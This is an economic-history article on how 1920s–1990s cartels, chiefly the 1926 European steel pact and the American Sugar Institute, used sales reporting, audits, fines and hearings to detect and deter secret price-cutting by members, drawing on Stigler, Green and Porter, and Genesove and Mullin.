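# How cartels used sales reports, audits and compensation to catch secret cheating

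## Why members of a secret agreement need to check one another

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to raise prices or limit sales. Most countries now forbid such agreements, so members can't sue one that breaks its promise. If the cheater is careful, they may never find out. Some cartels therefore set up ways to check on their members. In the citric acid, lysine (an additive for animal feed) and vitamin cartels of the 1990s, members reported their sales to the group and compared the figures with a quota, the volume or market share that each member was allowed to sell. Some of them also compensated one another for the difference. An earlier American group, the Sugar Institute of 1927 to 1936, had no quotas and policed the terms of sale instead. Firms accepted these checks because every member stood to gain by cheating, even though the checks took work and, in an illegal cartel,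 left evidence for prosecutors.

### What a secret price cut earns

Suppose four firms sell the same chemical. A ton costs each of them $60 to make, and they have agreed to charge $100. Buyers want 400 tons a month and split their orders evenly, so each firm sells 100 tons and earns $4,000. Now one firm secretly offers $95 to a few of its rivals' customers and wins 30 extra tons. It still earns $4,000 from its regular customers, who pay $100, and it earns another $1,050 from the new ones (30 tons at a margin of $35). Each of the three rivals loses ten tons and $400. The discount therefore raises the firm's own profit but lowers the group's total by $150.

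The price cutter gains only while its offer stays secret. If the rivals learn of the offer, they match it and win their customers back. Everyone then charges $95, and the price cutter earns $3,500, less than it earned by keeping its word. It also has to hide the offer from its regular customers, who would ask for the same price.

A cartel member can undercut the agreed price without openly lowering its own. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, describes a case among makers of graphite electrodes, which steelworks use in their furnaces. The cartel had set a premium of 10 percent for 28-inch electrodes and 40 percent for 30-inch ones. One member, Showa Denko, began selling a 28.75-inch model at the 28-inch price. The others regarded this as cheating, and the two largest demanded that it charge the 30-inch price or stop, so it stopped. In industrial gases, where a firm could have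 kept to the agreed price but delivered for free, the cartel also fixed minimum transport charges.

### Telling cheating from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) took the incentive to cheat as given and asked how the other members would notice. He saw enforcement as mostly detection, because once rivals know about a price cut they match it, and the cheater no longer gains from it. A cartel that detects cuts slowly has to keep its price near the competitive level, where members gain little from undercutting.

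The more customers a firm gives a secret discount, the more likely its rivals are to find out. If the chance that a rival hears about any one discount is 1 percent, a firm that gives the discount to *n* customers escapes notice with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. With 100 customers, the chance that somebody hears is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. Stigler concluded that cartel members should hold their price for small buyers and cheat, if at all, on sales to a few big ones.

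If nobody reveals the cheating, a firm has to infer it from the customers it loses, and firms lose customers for many reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in every 50 may just be unlucky to lose 20, but should suspect the die after losing 400 in 1,000.

Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals' losses looked suspicious. In his model, a firm suspects a rival when the firm's losses of old customers and the rival's gains of them are both more than one standard deviation above average. With five sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 percent chance that a buyer returns to its regular supplier, a cheat can take extra sales equal to 5.6 percent of its normal volume from each rival, or about 22 percent in all, without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers, the figure falls to 2.6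 percent per rival, because chance gains and losses even out over a larger number of customers. The test can also implicate a rival that hasn't cheated, since Stigler estimated that chance alone would push a firm's losses and a given rival's gains over both thresholds about one time in ten.

Edward Green and Robert Porter built a formal model of such false alarms in 1984. In it, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on their total output and on demand, which varies randomly. Every firm sees the price, but none sees demand or a rival's output (Harrington and Skrzypacz, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, 2011). So when the price is low, the firms cannot tell whether somebody oversold or buyers wanted less. They can, however, follow a rule that if the price drops below a trigger level, they all return to competitive selling, or a price war, for a set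 number of months and then cooperate again.

In the four-firm example, a member could cheat by producing too much, for the same gain of $1,050 a month. Suppose a price war lasts six months and cuts each firm's monthly profit from $4,000 to $500, that weak demand alone starts one in 4 percent of months, and that overselling raises the risk to 20 percent. The added risk costs the cheating firm about $3,000 for every month it oversells, so it does better to stay honest, as does every other firm. But even when they all stay honest, a price war breaks out after an average of 25 months of cooperation.

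When the price collapses, each firm in the model can work out that nobody cheated and that weak demand was to blame, but they fight a price war anyway. If they let a low price pass because they believed everyone was innocent, overselling would carry no risk from then on, and members would have no reason to keep to the agreement.

A price war punishes every member, even though possibly none of them cheated. If the members knew how much each firm had sold, they could charge the one that oversold and keep the price unchanged. Stigler had already written that, where output is easy to inspect, the ideal method is to fix market shares, inspect output, and redistribute the gains and losses when a firm departs from its quota. He noted that legal cartels used this method widely, while illegal ones had to worry about the traces that payments and output records leave. The makers of citric acid and lysine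 took that risk. They sold to industrial buyers at privately negotiated prices, so each member knew only its own prices and sales, a situation economists call private monitoring. They therefore had even less information than the firms in Green and Porter's model.

A scheme like Stigler's involves three separate tasks. Someone has to collect a sales figure from every member, and someone has to verify it, since a firm that has oversold would like to report less than it sold. The members then have to settle accounts by agreeing what a firm above its quota owes and getting it to pay. A cartel can succeed at one task and still fail at another, for example by gathering accurate figures but failing to collect any payments.

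### The steel agreement of 1926

On 30 September 1926 the steelmakers of Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded a cartel to restrain output, at a time when Europe had far more steelworks than it needed. It was legal and public, so its terms are known in detail. The Saar, a German-speaking territory then under League of Nations rule, had a quota of its own. The first quotas assumed total output of 25,278,000 tons a year. Divided by four, that gives roughly these quarterly allowances:

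| National group | Share (percent) | Tons per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40.45 | 2,556,000 |
| France | 31.89 | 2,015,000 |
| Belgium | 12.57 | 794,000 |
| Luxembourg | 8.55 | 540,000 |
| Saar | 6.54 | 413,000 |

Harrington and Skrzypacz quote the articles that set up the checking. Article 5 called for a monthly figure for "each country's actual net production of crude steel", but the quoted sentence gives no procedure for verifying it. Under Articles 6 and 7, a country above its quarterly quota paid a fine of $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and a country below its quota received $2 per missing ton from the fund. According to Berger (1995), in *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes*, every country also paid a levy of $1 on each ton it made, and compensation stopped at a shortfall of 10 percent of the quota.

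Suppose that in one quarter Germany produces 100,000 tons above its quota and Belgium 100,000 tons below. Leaving the levy aside, Germany owes $400,000. Belgium would get $200,000 at $2 a ton, but the cap limits its claim to about 79,400 tons, so it receives roughly $159,000. The other $241,000 stays in the fund. The system takes money from a member above its quota and gives some of it to one below. Later cartels often made such transfers by having the firm above its quota buy product from those below instead of sending cash.

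A fine of $4 a ton deters only sales that would earn less than that, and at least one negotiator, Emile Mayrisch, wanted it that way. Mayrisch was the director of the Luxembourg steelmaker Arbed and became the cartel's first president. Barthel's *Emile Mayrisch et le pacte international de l'acier des années vingt* reconstructs the bargaining from Arbed's archives. Mayrisch was about to install bigger furnaces and expected to exceed his quota, so he wanted a fine that would stop small works but that a large one could sometimes afford to pay. The German steelmaker Fritz Thyssen wanted to raise the proposed fine from $4 to $5, and many French and Belgian firms also wanted a heavy fine, but Mayrisch kept it at $4. The draft had set compensation at the same rate as the fine. Mayrisch had it cut to $2 so that badly equipped works could not live off the fund instead of making steel.

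Within three months, German demand was recovering faster than expected and German works were exceeding their quota. By Barthel's account, payments into the common fund reached $1.3 million in the first quarter, equal to the fine on 325,000 tons. The Germans threatened to leave. *The Iron Pact*, a newspaper telegram of February 1927, reported that they had withdrawn their resignations in return for revised quotas and lower payments. After that, Barthel writes, the members deliberately set the production programme too high and kept reducing the German penalties. *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933* (Barbezat 1989) gives the basic scale in use by August 1928: $1 a ton for output up to 7.5 percent over quota, $2 from there to 10 percent, and the old $4 only beyond that. On this scale, the German excess in the example would have cost $100,000 instead of $400,000.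 Meanwhile, Arbed was drawing money from the fund while exceeding its quota.

Historians disagree about why the Germans oversold. Barthel points to the home market, as does Gillingham's *A Case of Continuity* (1979). In *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, a summary of his dissertation, Barbezat found that the large payments came from rising exports and were smaller than newspapers reported at the time. The outcome is less disputed. The members could not agree on new terms in 1929 and extended the old ones to March 1930 as a stopgap. Gillingham dates the final breakdown to 1931, when Belgian firms dumped steel abroad. In 1933 the original members founded a new cartel limited to exports.

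Barthel attributes the pact's failure to the way members settled what they owed, not to false figures. Even with accurate output figures, the member that owed the most could get its bill reduced by threatening to leave. Fines probably did little to keep the pact going for as long as it lasted. Barbezat concludes that it never managed to fix the members' shares of production, but that it did limit trade between them, which let each country's steelmakers organise a cartel at home. In Barthel's account, too, the steelmakers kept up the appearance of a pact because they valued the side deals that came with it.

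### Where the evidence comes from

Historians can follow the steel pact through company archives because its members had no reason to destroy their papers. Illegal cartels are harder to study. For the Sugar Institute, historians have the records of a case that went to the US Supreme Court and more than 500 pages of private notes on its meetings by Louis Placé, an executive at one of the refineries. For the cartels of the 1990s, the main source is the European Commission, whose cartel decisions run from 30 to over 200 pages and often describe meetings, quotas and payments in detail. The US Department of Justice usually issues only a press release of a page or two. Harrington's survey covers about 20 cartels from Commission decisions of 2000 to 2004, around two-thirds of the relevant cases in those years.

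He attaches two warnings to it. The first is that he could study only cartels that an authority had discovered and successfully prosecuted. These may have been caught because they were less effective, though he says the direction of the bias is unclear. Stigler had similarly complained in 1964 that the literature was full of conspiracies that collapsed through secret price-cutting, because those that held together were less likely to come to light. On the other hand, the prosecuted cases may make checking schemes look more common than they were, since a cartel that circulates monthly sales figures and arranges compensation leaves more for investigators to find than one that relies on a handshake.

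Harrington also warns that the story comes mostly from the prosecution, and the defendants might have told it differently. Many of the firms did supply inside information, but they had something to gain, because leniency programmes reduce the fine for a member that confesses. Placé wrote for half a dozen colleagues and had no such motive, although his notes cover only January 1929 to mid-1930 and give one refinery's view of the others.

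## What the sugar refiners agreed to report and what they withheld

Like the European steelmakers, American cane sugar refiners had far more capacity than they needed in the 1920s. Forty years earlier, refiners in the same position had merged into a single trust, but by 1927 antitrust law ruled out another merger. Fifteen firms refined nearly all the imported raw cane sugar processed in the country. They told the court that their excess capacity was about 50 percent, according to the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Sugar Institute* (Mack 1934). The U.S. Supreme Court, ruling on their appeal in 1936, gave a figure of at least 30 percent. Most of the firms had begun to cut prices secretly. At least 30 percent of all the sugar they sold in 1927 carried a secret discount, though five of the fifteen had never given one.

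*The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) reconstructs what the refiners did about this from the trial record and the notes of Louis Placé, vice president of McCahan, a Philadelphia refiner. In June 1927 the presidents of five refineries met a lawyer, Wilbur Cummings, to discuss a trade association. All fifteen firms sent someone to a meeting in New York that December, and fourteen founded the Sugar Institute. The fifteenth, California and Hawaiian, was the third largest refiner. It competed mainly with beet sugar producers in the West and joined their association instead. Cummings had shown the plan to the Department of Justice, which raised no objection but warned that it might still prosecute, as it did in 1931.

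The Institute's Code of Ethics, adopted on 7 January 1928, required members to sell only at publicly announced prices and on the same terms to everyone. It condemned discounts for large orders, special allowances for storage or freight, and other favours that could conceal a price cut. It set no prices or quotas, and the Institute had no compensation scheme. American, the largest refiner, proposed limiting each firm's output by a formula based on its capacity during the First World War. The members discussed this at length in April 1929 but decided nothing. American's president, W. Edward Foster, later blamed the Institute's lawyer, who would not let them discuss it "on a basis which could bring actual results".

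A refiner could compare its own deliveries with the industry's, even though there were no quotas against which to check a rival's sales. McCahan had 3.6 percent of the market in 1927, so in a month when the industry delivered a million bags, it could expect to deliver about 36,000. Suppose it delivered only 30,000. Weak demand would explain the shortfall if the industry total had dropped to about 833,000. But if the total was still a million, McCahan had lost customers to other refiners, and a secret price cut was one possible reason.

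### Weekly reports and a veto

At the founding meeting, somebody proposed requiring members to submit any report the Institute asked for. Arbuckle Brothers, a Brooklyn refiner, refused. Its representative later testified that the firm would not agree in advance to hand over whatever information others might want about its business. The by-laws therefore bound a member to a reporting plan only if that member had approved it. The Institute also couldn't easily punish a member, because expulsion required the votes of two-thirds of the directors present and every firm had a seat on the board.

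The members nevertheless came to send the Institute weekly figures for their output (which the trade called "melt"), deliveries and stocks, with deliveries broken down by state. Refiners had never had such figures before. A trade journal had published weekly output and deliveries, but its figures were partly estimates. Only two refiners gave it their actual deliveries, and it had no figures by state. The Institute also exchanged monthly delivery figures with the beet producers' association, because beet sugar made up about 14 percent of American consumption and a total without it would have been misleading.

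The refiners reported their own figures, and the Institute's staff took care to keep these reports private. They gave each refiner a letter and copied its numbers onto standard forms that carried the letter instead of the name. In most cases they then sent members only industry totals. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that the staff ever leaked an individual report. When an annual summary of the totals reached an economics professor, members were upset and took the matter to the executive committee.

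The refiners may have been this cautious partly for legal reasons. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned a lumber association that circulated the details of each member's sales, and in 1925 it allowed a flooring association that summarised or masked its members' figures before circulating them. Members may also have been willing to show their books to a neutral office but not to one another.

The sources disagree on how much the refiners kept secret. The Sugar Institute's *Brief for Appellants* (1935) lists the output and deliveries of individual refiners among the statistics sent to members every week. The refiners' lawyers explained how a member could use them. If McCahan's share fell, the industry total wouldn't show why, but the individual figures might. McCahan had reason to worry if Pennsylvania, its neighbour in Philadelphia, had gained, but not if the gain was by the two Pacific Coast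 refiners, with which it hardly competed. Placé's notes end in 1930, five years before the brief, so the members may have begun to share more in between. Even in Placé's time they exchanged one set of figures firm by firm, on contracts awaiting delivery.

In his letters, Placé used the numbers to compare McCahan with the other refiners. In June 1931 McCahan's stocks were higher than a year before, which might have meant that it was losing sales to secret discounts. But its share of the industry's stocks had fallen, so the other refiners' stocks had grown even faster. A month later he defended McCahan's Illinois stocks by pointing out that it had 16.5 percent of the sales there and only 8.9 percent of the stocks.

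### How the exchange of sales figures failed

Deliveries were a slow way to detect a price cut because of how refiners sold sugar. Most sales came during what the trade called "moves". A refiner announced that its price would rise, usually the next day, and if the others followed, customers hurried to buy about a month's supply at the old price. They then took delivery over the next thirty days or more. A secret discount could therefore win orders in a day, while the sugar left the refinery over the following weeks. Sales figures would have shown the shift at once, but because the refiners agreed to share only the combined total, a firm would still have had to guess which rival had gained.

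The need for sales statistics came up at a directors' meeting on 14 March 1929. Rolph, the president of California and Hawaiian, suspected that his company had sold too little on the last move because eastern refiners were letting customers take delivery late. He said he would look into it and, if he was right, cut the price again. Sydney Ballou, the Institute's executive secretary, responded by arguing for sales statistics, which he said would make it impossible to hold "an imaginary grievance". He was describing a price war that starts even though no one has cheated, the kind Green and Porter later modelled.

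Foster refused, saying that American's sales were nobody else's business and that the company had taken this position from the start. In response, National and Pennsylvania, the next largest members, stopped reporting their sales, and so did the much smaller Federal. Two weeks later, on 28 March, Ballou announced that he had sent the figures for the last move only to the refiners that were reporting. Any other firm could have them by sending in its own.

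In a memo for the founders' meeting in early April, Placé complained that members "arbitrarily assumed the right to refuse" any figures they didn't want to reveal, and he proposed an executive with binding authority. The founders referred the matter to a statistics committee and declared its decisions binding, but set no penalty for ignoring them. Members became more willing to report output, deliveries and stocks, but American, National and Arbuckle still refused to report sales.

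California and Hawaiian joined the Institute in September 1929 and reported its sales until February 1930, when it stopped because five other refiners weren't reporting theirs. The board took up the question again on 13 March. American, National and Arbuckle said they were "unalterably opposed". Four more firms said they would report only if everybody did. The remaining eight agreed to keep reporting and to receive their combined total. By 15 May only four were still reporting, and the Institute gave up collecting sales figures.

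The shares of output in 1927 show how little of the industry the last totals covered:

| Position on sales figures, March to May 1930 | Refiners | Combined share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused outright | American, National, Arbuckle | 52.9 |
| Would report only if all did | California and Hawaiian, McCahan, Spreckels (formerly Federal), Colonial | 19.4 |
| Agreed to continue in March, gone by May | Pennsylvania, Western, Godchaux, Revere | 18.4 |
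| Still reporting in May | Savannah, Imperial, Texas, Henderson | 9.2 |

### Why the biggest firms left first

American had a quarter of the market and five plants, from Boston to New Orleans, so it could already judge demand fairly well from its own orders. If every firm had reported, American would have supplied a quarter of the total and learned about the other three-quarters, while Henderson, the smallest refiner, would have supplied about 1 percent and learned about the other 99. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the large firms considered such an exchange unfavorable to them.

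Each departure then made pooling sales figures a bad trade for another refiner. If the five firms missing in February 1930 were the same ones that held out in March, California and Hawaiian accounted for about a quarter of the sales still in the pool. It gave the others good information about the West Coast but got poor information about the East in return, because the biggest eastern refiners were absent. After it and McCahan left, Pennsylvania was the largest remaining firm, also with about a quarter of the pool, and it had left by May.

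Ballou's rule could not stop this. A firm that didn't report was denied only the total, which became less useful each time a firm left. Genesove and Mullin cite a model by Xavier Vives in which firms do share their information when outsiders can't get it, provided that joining doesn't cost too much. But that model assumes no firm is large enough to affect the market by itself, and the two largest sugar refiners together had 47 percent of theirs.

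As the pool shrinks, its total also reveals more about each remaining firm. If Henderson had doubled its sales on a move, the total for all fifteen refiners would have risen by about 1 percent, which nobody would have noticed, but the total for the last four would have risen by 12 percent. The only other firms that received the four-firm total were Savannah, Imperial and Texas, all southern refiners like Henderson. Each could subtract its own sales to find the other three's combined sales.

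Size doesn't explain every refusal. Colonial was one of the smallest refiners, and Genesove and Mullin think it was probably hiding violations of the code, some of which it later admitted. They have no explanation for Federal, which had less than 3 percent of the market when it stopped reporting in 1929. Refusing wasn't a reliable sign of guilt either. Arbuckle was among the firmest opponents of reporting, yet it was one of the five refiners that had given no secret discounts before the Institute existed.

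The large firms had joined because they stood to gain most from a higher price. They may have thought that output and delivery figures were enough to catch a cheat, or to clear a firm wrongly suspected of cheating. The Institute raised the refiners' margins whether or not it had sales figures. In a published comment on the study, the economist Margaret Levenstein asked whether economists should therefore revise their ideas of how much information a cartel needs. It's a fair question, though the refiners had other ways of finding out about discounts, including investigators.

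### Who could look at a refiner's books

An audit here means that an outsider checks a firm's own report against its records or stocks. The Institute audited consignment stocks, the sugar that refiners kept in distant warehouses to supply local customers, but it never audited anyone's figures for output, deliveries or sales.

A refiner that stored sugar with a customer or broker could hide a price cut by not charging for a service or by accepting a false delivery date. The Sugar Institute's lawyers explained that the price often changed from one day to the next, so a broker could save a customer 10 or 15 cents a bag by moving the reported date by a day or two. Under the code, refiners were therefore not to store sugar with customers or brokers, or in warehouses connected to them. In May 1929 the board authorised investigators to follow up complaints.

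An Institute employee named Patterson did some of the investigating. He reported that the Webster Grocery Company, a customer of the Louisiana refiner Godchaux, had ties to warehouses. Godchaux objected, and the enforcement committee had an outside firm, Proudfoot-Chinal, investigate again. In September 1929, when the board was planning a national investigation of warehouses, somebody suggested Patterson for the job. Godchaux's representative called Patterson "inefficient, biased, and liable to make unsupported accusations" and said he would never let him into the company's offices again. Others defended Patterson, but the board hired an outside agency instead, though not Proudfoot-Chinal, which was too small for the job.

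Outsiders didn't know the sugar business. The accounting firm Haskins and Sells, which the Institute engaged to audit the consignment stocks, admitted at the outset that it had never done such an audit. The refiners had experienced staff, but the Institute did not use them, presumably because no refiner would have trusted a competitor's employees to be impartial.

Every audit also depended on the consent of the firm concerned. In May 1929 Colonial had told the board that refiners should be willing to open their books whenever someone suspected a violation. Others agreed but saw no need for a resolution, because nobody had ever refused. That November Godchaux withdrew its permission for an audit of its stocks. It said it had agreed on condition that Colonial be audited too, and the Institute didn't even know which warehouses Colonial was using. Genesove and Mullin found no other case of a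 refiner withdrawing consent, but this one shows that an audit by consent can fail in much the same way as the sales figures did, because one firm can use another's secrecy to excuse its own.

The trial court found that the Institute had examined refiners' files when it suspected a particular firm, and the Institute's lawyers defended the practice. According to Mack's opinion, investigations cost about $29,000 in 1930, out of a budget of $838,000 that went mostly to advertising.

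### The one false report on record

Genesove and Mullin were surprised to find no sign that any member had falsified its output, deliveries or sales. But nobody audited those figures, and a successful lie would have left no trace, so this is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. A refiner that had won customers with secret discounts also had some reason to underreport its sales, because the reported industry total would then be too low and its rivals' shares would look normal.

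Refiners would have found it hard to keep lying about output. It takes about 107 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined, and raw sugar has no other use. Refiners could see roughly how much raw sugar a rival was buying, and the Customs House had accurate figures for imports. Because firms stored raw sugar for varying lengths of time, these figures couldn't be used to check a single week's report, but a false figure for a whole year would have stood out. Brokers and customers also talked, so a liar's reports would have had to match what they knew. Genesove and Mullin add that some executives may have disliked lying or worried about their reputation, and that the Institute could always have ordered an audit later.

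The veto probably helped keep the reports honest. A refiner that wanted to hide its sales could decline to report them, which was easier than inventing a number and carried no penalty beyond losing the total. There was also no money at stake, because nobody in the Sugar Institute paid or received anything based on a report. Under the steel pact of 1926, by contrast, a country saved as much as $4 for each ton of excess output it hid. The Institute's apparently honest figures are therefore a poor guide to what firms do when a payment depends on what they report.

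The exception was undelivered contracts. The Institute wanted customers to take all their sugar within thirty days, because letting a favoured buyer wait while the price rose amounted to a discount. By August 1929 refiners were reporting, after each move, how much sugar they had sold but not delivered, and how much of that sugar customers had not yet specified by grade. The staff circulated these numbers firm by firm. A refiner with a lot of sugar still undelivered shortly before the deadline was probably going to let its customers run late. Some refiners at first refused to supply the figures, but gave in when others withheld theirs or threatened to.

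In January 1930 National's representative told Placé and a staff member that he had definite evidence that some refiners were falsely reporting contracts as specified when they had no real instructions from the customer. When the enforcement committee met, American and Spreckels admitted that they had large undelivered balances with the grocery chain A&P, a major buyer of sugar. A&P had sent them dummy instructions, which it meant to cancel later, and they had counted the contracts as specified. National had refused similar instructions from A&P and had reported its A&P contracts as unspecified. It announced that it would stop supplying figures, but a week later it agreed to resume on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

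National could recognise the trick because the same customer had tried it on National. A false report involving only one refiner and one buyer would have been much harder to catch. It also seems significant that the falsified numbers were ones the staff did not pool. A large balance of undelivered sugar could be traced directly to the firm that reported it, so American and Spreckels had more reason to hide one than if the firms' figures had been combined.

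### The code they proposed in 1933

In August 1933 the refiners got a chance to redesign the system. The Agricultural Adjustment Act, a New Deal law, offered possible relief from antitrust rules to industries that submitted a code of fair competition, and at first it seemed that the government would enforce these codes. The refiners' draft condemned the same practices as the Code of Ethics but dropped the veto on reports. The board could demand statistics from any member on matters the code covered and send in public accountants for "periodic checks or audits of refiners' books and records" without asking permission each time. A firm that refused could lose its government licence to operate and would owe damages for breach of contract.

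The draft also gave the largest firms more say. Changing the code required a majority of the directors and the consent of refiners with two-thirds of the market. At their 1927 market shares, American and National could together have blocked any change, though neither could have alone. The firms that had refused to report their sales were now willing to accept compulsory reporting, under rules they could stop others from changing.

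The secretary of agriculture rejected the draft because it did too little to protect consumers. The refiners kept the stronger powers in two later plans, but neither took effect. One of these, from 1935, would have fined refiners for violations, including refusing to supply statistics. The fine was 25 cents per hundred pounds of the sugar concerned, about half of what a refiner earned on it before fixed costs.

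The courts objected that buyers could not see all the statistics the refiners shared. The Sugar Institute had published national totals for output and deliveries, from which buyers could work out how total stocks were changing, but it had withheld the figures for individual refiners and states. Its lawyers replied that no buyer had ever asked for those. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the refiners from pooling figures on output, sales, deliveries and stocks unless buyers could get them too. Refiners could still keep other details of their business confidential if buyers had no proper interest in them. The Court also struck down the requirement to stick to announced prices, which had been the main purpose of the code. The members gave up on a trade association that November, and the trade journal went back to publishing estimates of weekly output and deliveries,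 with no figures for sales or for individual states.

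## How the sugar refiners judged accusations of cheating

The refiners never pooled enough sales figures to expose a cheat, so the Sugar Institute relied on direct evidence of secret discounts, such as invoices and investigators' reports. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses Placé's notes to follow what the members did with that evidence. The notes cover nearly a hundred meetings over eighteen months, along with some of the informal talk afterwards. Placé testified that he regularly destroyed them once he had the official minutes, which revealed much less. At one recorded meeting, American's president actively helped coordinate a change in how refiners charged for freight. He later denied that the refiners had ever discussed it, which Genesove and Mullin call perjury.

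### Making a discount visible

Refiners often matched an open price cut within minutes, and buyers knew to wait for this. Only a hidden discount could win customers, and a refiner could hide one in almost any term of a sugar contract. The Institute's rules made contracts uniform so that a special deal would stand out.

Damaged sugar normally sells for less, so a refiner could give a favoured customer a secret discount by shipping good sugar and invoicing it as damaged. If questioned, the refiner could insist that the sugar had been damaged. The Sugar Institute required refiners to report the amount, location, reason and price of every sale of damaged sugar, and it sent the details to the other members.

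A broker with its own warehouse could give a customer cheap storage, and the refiner could compensate the broker by passing it an order that the refiner had received directly. The invoice for the sugar would still show the full price. At first the Institute banned storage only in warehouses that customers owned. Refiners responded by moving stocks to warehouses with ties to brokers, and the Institute had to extend the ban.

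The 30-day limit on deliveries was aimed at discounts given as extra delivery time. Suppose a refiner sells sugar at $5.00 per hundred pounds and the price then rises to $5.20. If the refiner lets one customer take delivery over 45 days, that customer can order an extra two weeks' supply at the old price. The customer then pays 20 cents less per hundred pounds for that sugar than its competitors do, and also saves on storage and interest.

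Uniform terms meant giving up savings. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred to receive their sugar by barge, but the Institute refused to allow this even if they paid the much higher rail rate, because barge shipments made discounts easier to hide. Customers who had bought more than they could use within 30 days resold the excess at 5 to 20 cents below the refiners' price. Placé didn't want even differences in loading costs to affect what customers paid, and wrote to the Institute that "those enjoying more economical loading conditions can pocket the profits".

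Some of the rules may have saved the refiners money by giving customers less. The Institute gave customers seven days instead of fourteen to qualify for the cash discount, and it halved the number of cities where refiners kept stocks. Genesove and Mullin accept that saving money was part of the purpose. But that doesn't explain why the Institute banned discounts for large orders, or why it didn't reduce the number of sugar grades, even though producing so many burdened the smaller refineries.

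### Notice before a change of terms

The Code of Ethics couldn't cover every case, so the members settled the rest at their weekly meetings. They decided, for instance, that a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day, not on the same date of the next month, and that a refiner was allowed to entertain a broker. The Institute issued its rulings as Code Interpretations, and members cited past decisions as precedents. California and Hawaiian once asked whether the Institute could lawfully enforce the Interpretations, since the Department of Justice had approved only the Code. The Institute's lawyer replied that even national laws need courts to interpret them.

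A member could depart from a rule if it told the others first. Revere, a Boston refiner, told the Institute when it was considering lowering its rail charges to the water rate. Arbuckle told members about a cut in its freight rates before telling the public. Refiners didn't always give notice in time, and they usually reported sales of damaged sugar shortly after making them. The Department of Justice said that one rule required 15 days' notice before a member violated a board decision, but Genesove and Mullin found no independent confirmation.

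When a refiner gave its rivals notice of a change in terms, they could change their own at the same time, so the first refiner gained no head start. They also knew that the change wasn't a secret attempt to take their customers. In March 1930 Godchaux's representative praised Savannah, which had needed new terms to meet competition, for explaining them at a board meeting before announcing them to customers. Other refiners had recently announced changes without warning and provoked retaliation, "plunging the industry into deplorable and expensive practices".

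### From accusation to finding

A refiner that suspected another of cheating could argue its case at a meeting. On 14 March 1929, the day Foster refused to share American's sales figures, American accused Federal of secretly cutting its price by loading barges for free. Both refiners sold sugar "f.o.b.", or free on board. American argued that this obliged the refiner only to place the sugar within reach of the vessel's lifting gear. Several people testified that the trade had always understood the term this way and that the vessel had always paid for loading. Federal replied that "free on board" should be taken literally, and that American was describing a different term, "free alongside". Genesove and Mullin quote the arguments but report no ruling.

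American could have started loading barges for free itself instead of arguing. But Federal may have honestly believed that the other refiners did the same, in which case the members only had to agree on what the term meant. A refiner that retaliated on its own also risked looking like a cheat. When Godchaux withdrew permission for an audit of its stocks in protest at Colonial's conduct, the other refiners sided with neither. They said that whatever Colonial had done, Godchaux had "no right to secretly indulge in unethical practices", and that if it wanted to meet Colonial's competition, it had to do so openly.

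Some accusations turned out to be wrong. An Institute investigator once reported a discount on a large amount of powdered sugar when the refiner had given one on a single barrel of caked sugar. The members sometimes found that refiners had let customers take delivery late because of a shortage of barges or a problem with the vacuum pans used to boil sugar. Clerks and brokers also made mistakes with invoices and shipments.

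In March 1930 an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a serious violation by Godchaux: a sale to Edgar, a Detroit firm that worked as both a broker and a warehouse operator, a combination the Institute prohibited. Edgar was a big customer to lose, since according to Mack it handled about 2 percent of the sugar consumed in the United States in 1928. Placé later examined the invoice and concluded that it was "merely part of Godchaux's bookkeeping method". He still had no doubt that Edgar would eventually sell the 20 carloads, but he thought Godchaux "too clever" to leave such obvious proof. A week later the Institute notified all the refiners of "the error which apparently had been made".

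Godchaux went unpunished because the members wanted evidence that they could all check, and Placé's suspicion did not meet that standard. The standard protected refiners from false accusations, but it also let a refiner cheat without being punished if it kept careful books.

Government lawyers later described these proceedings as more or less formal trials. According to the summary of their argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports, Volume 297* (1936), they also mentioned a member that had announced it would absorb the railway's charge for moving cars between tracks. The Institute obtained a written apology and sent it to all the members, adding that the Institute shared the blame because it had not challenged the announcement.

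The refiners were much harder on brokers and warehouse operators than on one another. They could do without a broker, but they needed one another to keep the agreement going. The Institute drew up lists of brokers and warehouse operators with prohibited ties, and refiners stopped dealing with them. The refiners acknowledged that the "innocent must suffer with the guilty". The trial court found that many of these firms had acted in good faith and that the refiners had enforced the policy harshly, without regard for its effect on them.

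### What followed when a refiner had cheated

Refiners did cheat. Spreckels, formerly called Federal, won a Detroit chain store's business from National with a secret discount. It also overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. Usually, once the members had established that a refiner was at fault, it confessed or tried to justify itself, often by blaming a broker, then stopped, and the matter ended there. Since the refiner kept whatever it had already earned by cheating, this can't have done much to deter a first offence.

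To make a point, Arbuckle's representative once volunteered that his company had knowingly sold to a dummy corporation acting for Edgar. A National representative jumped up and asked the Institute to elect another chairman, because he refused to belong to an organisation whose members "brazenly admit" breaking its rules. Placé then saw him exchange glances with his National colleague and immediately calm down, and took this to mean that National had done the same.

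If the cheating persisted, or a refiner broke a rule openly, the others usually did the same. When one refiner charged the low barge rate for rail shipments, its rivals lowered their rail charges to match. When Arbuckle temporarily stopped following the Institute's sugar standards, National and Pennsylvania stopped too. Placé believed that some refiners weren't enforcing the 30-day limit, so he threatened to stop enforcing it at McCahan, and then he and others stopped.

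The weekly figures on undelivered contracts made this kind of matching quicker. In November 1929 the members briefly agreed that each could spread its deliveries over as many days as the slowest refiner needed, and they agreed not to tell their customers.

Matching could spread a violation as well as punish it. In the summer of 1929 the Institute proposed that every refiner send its customers a letter saying it would ship any undelivered sugar on the day their contract expired. Savannah agreed to send the letter but refused to act on it, because the Cuban refiner Hershey, which wasn't a member, had not enforced the time limit. Colonial then said it would enforce the limit only if Savannah and the refiner California and Hawaiian did.

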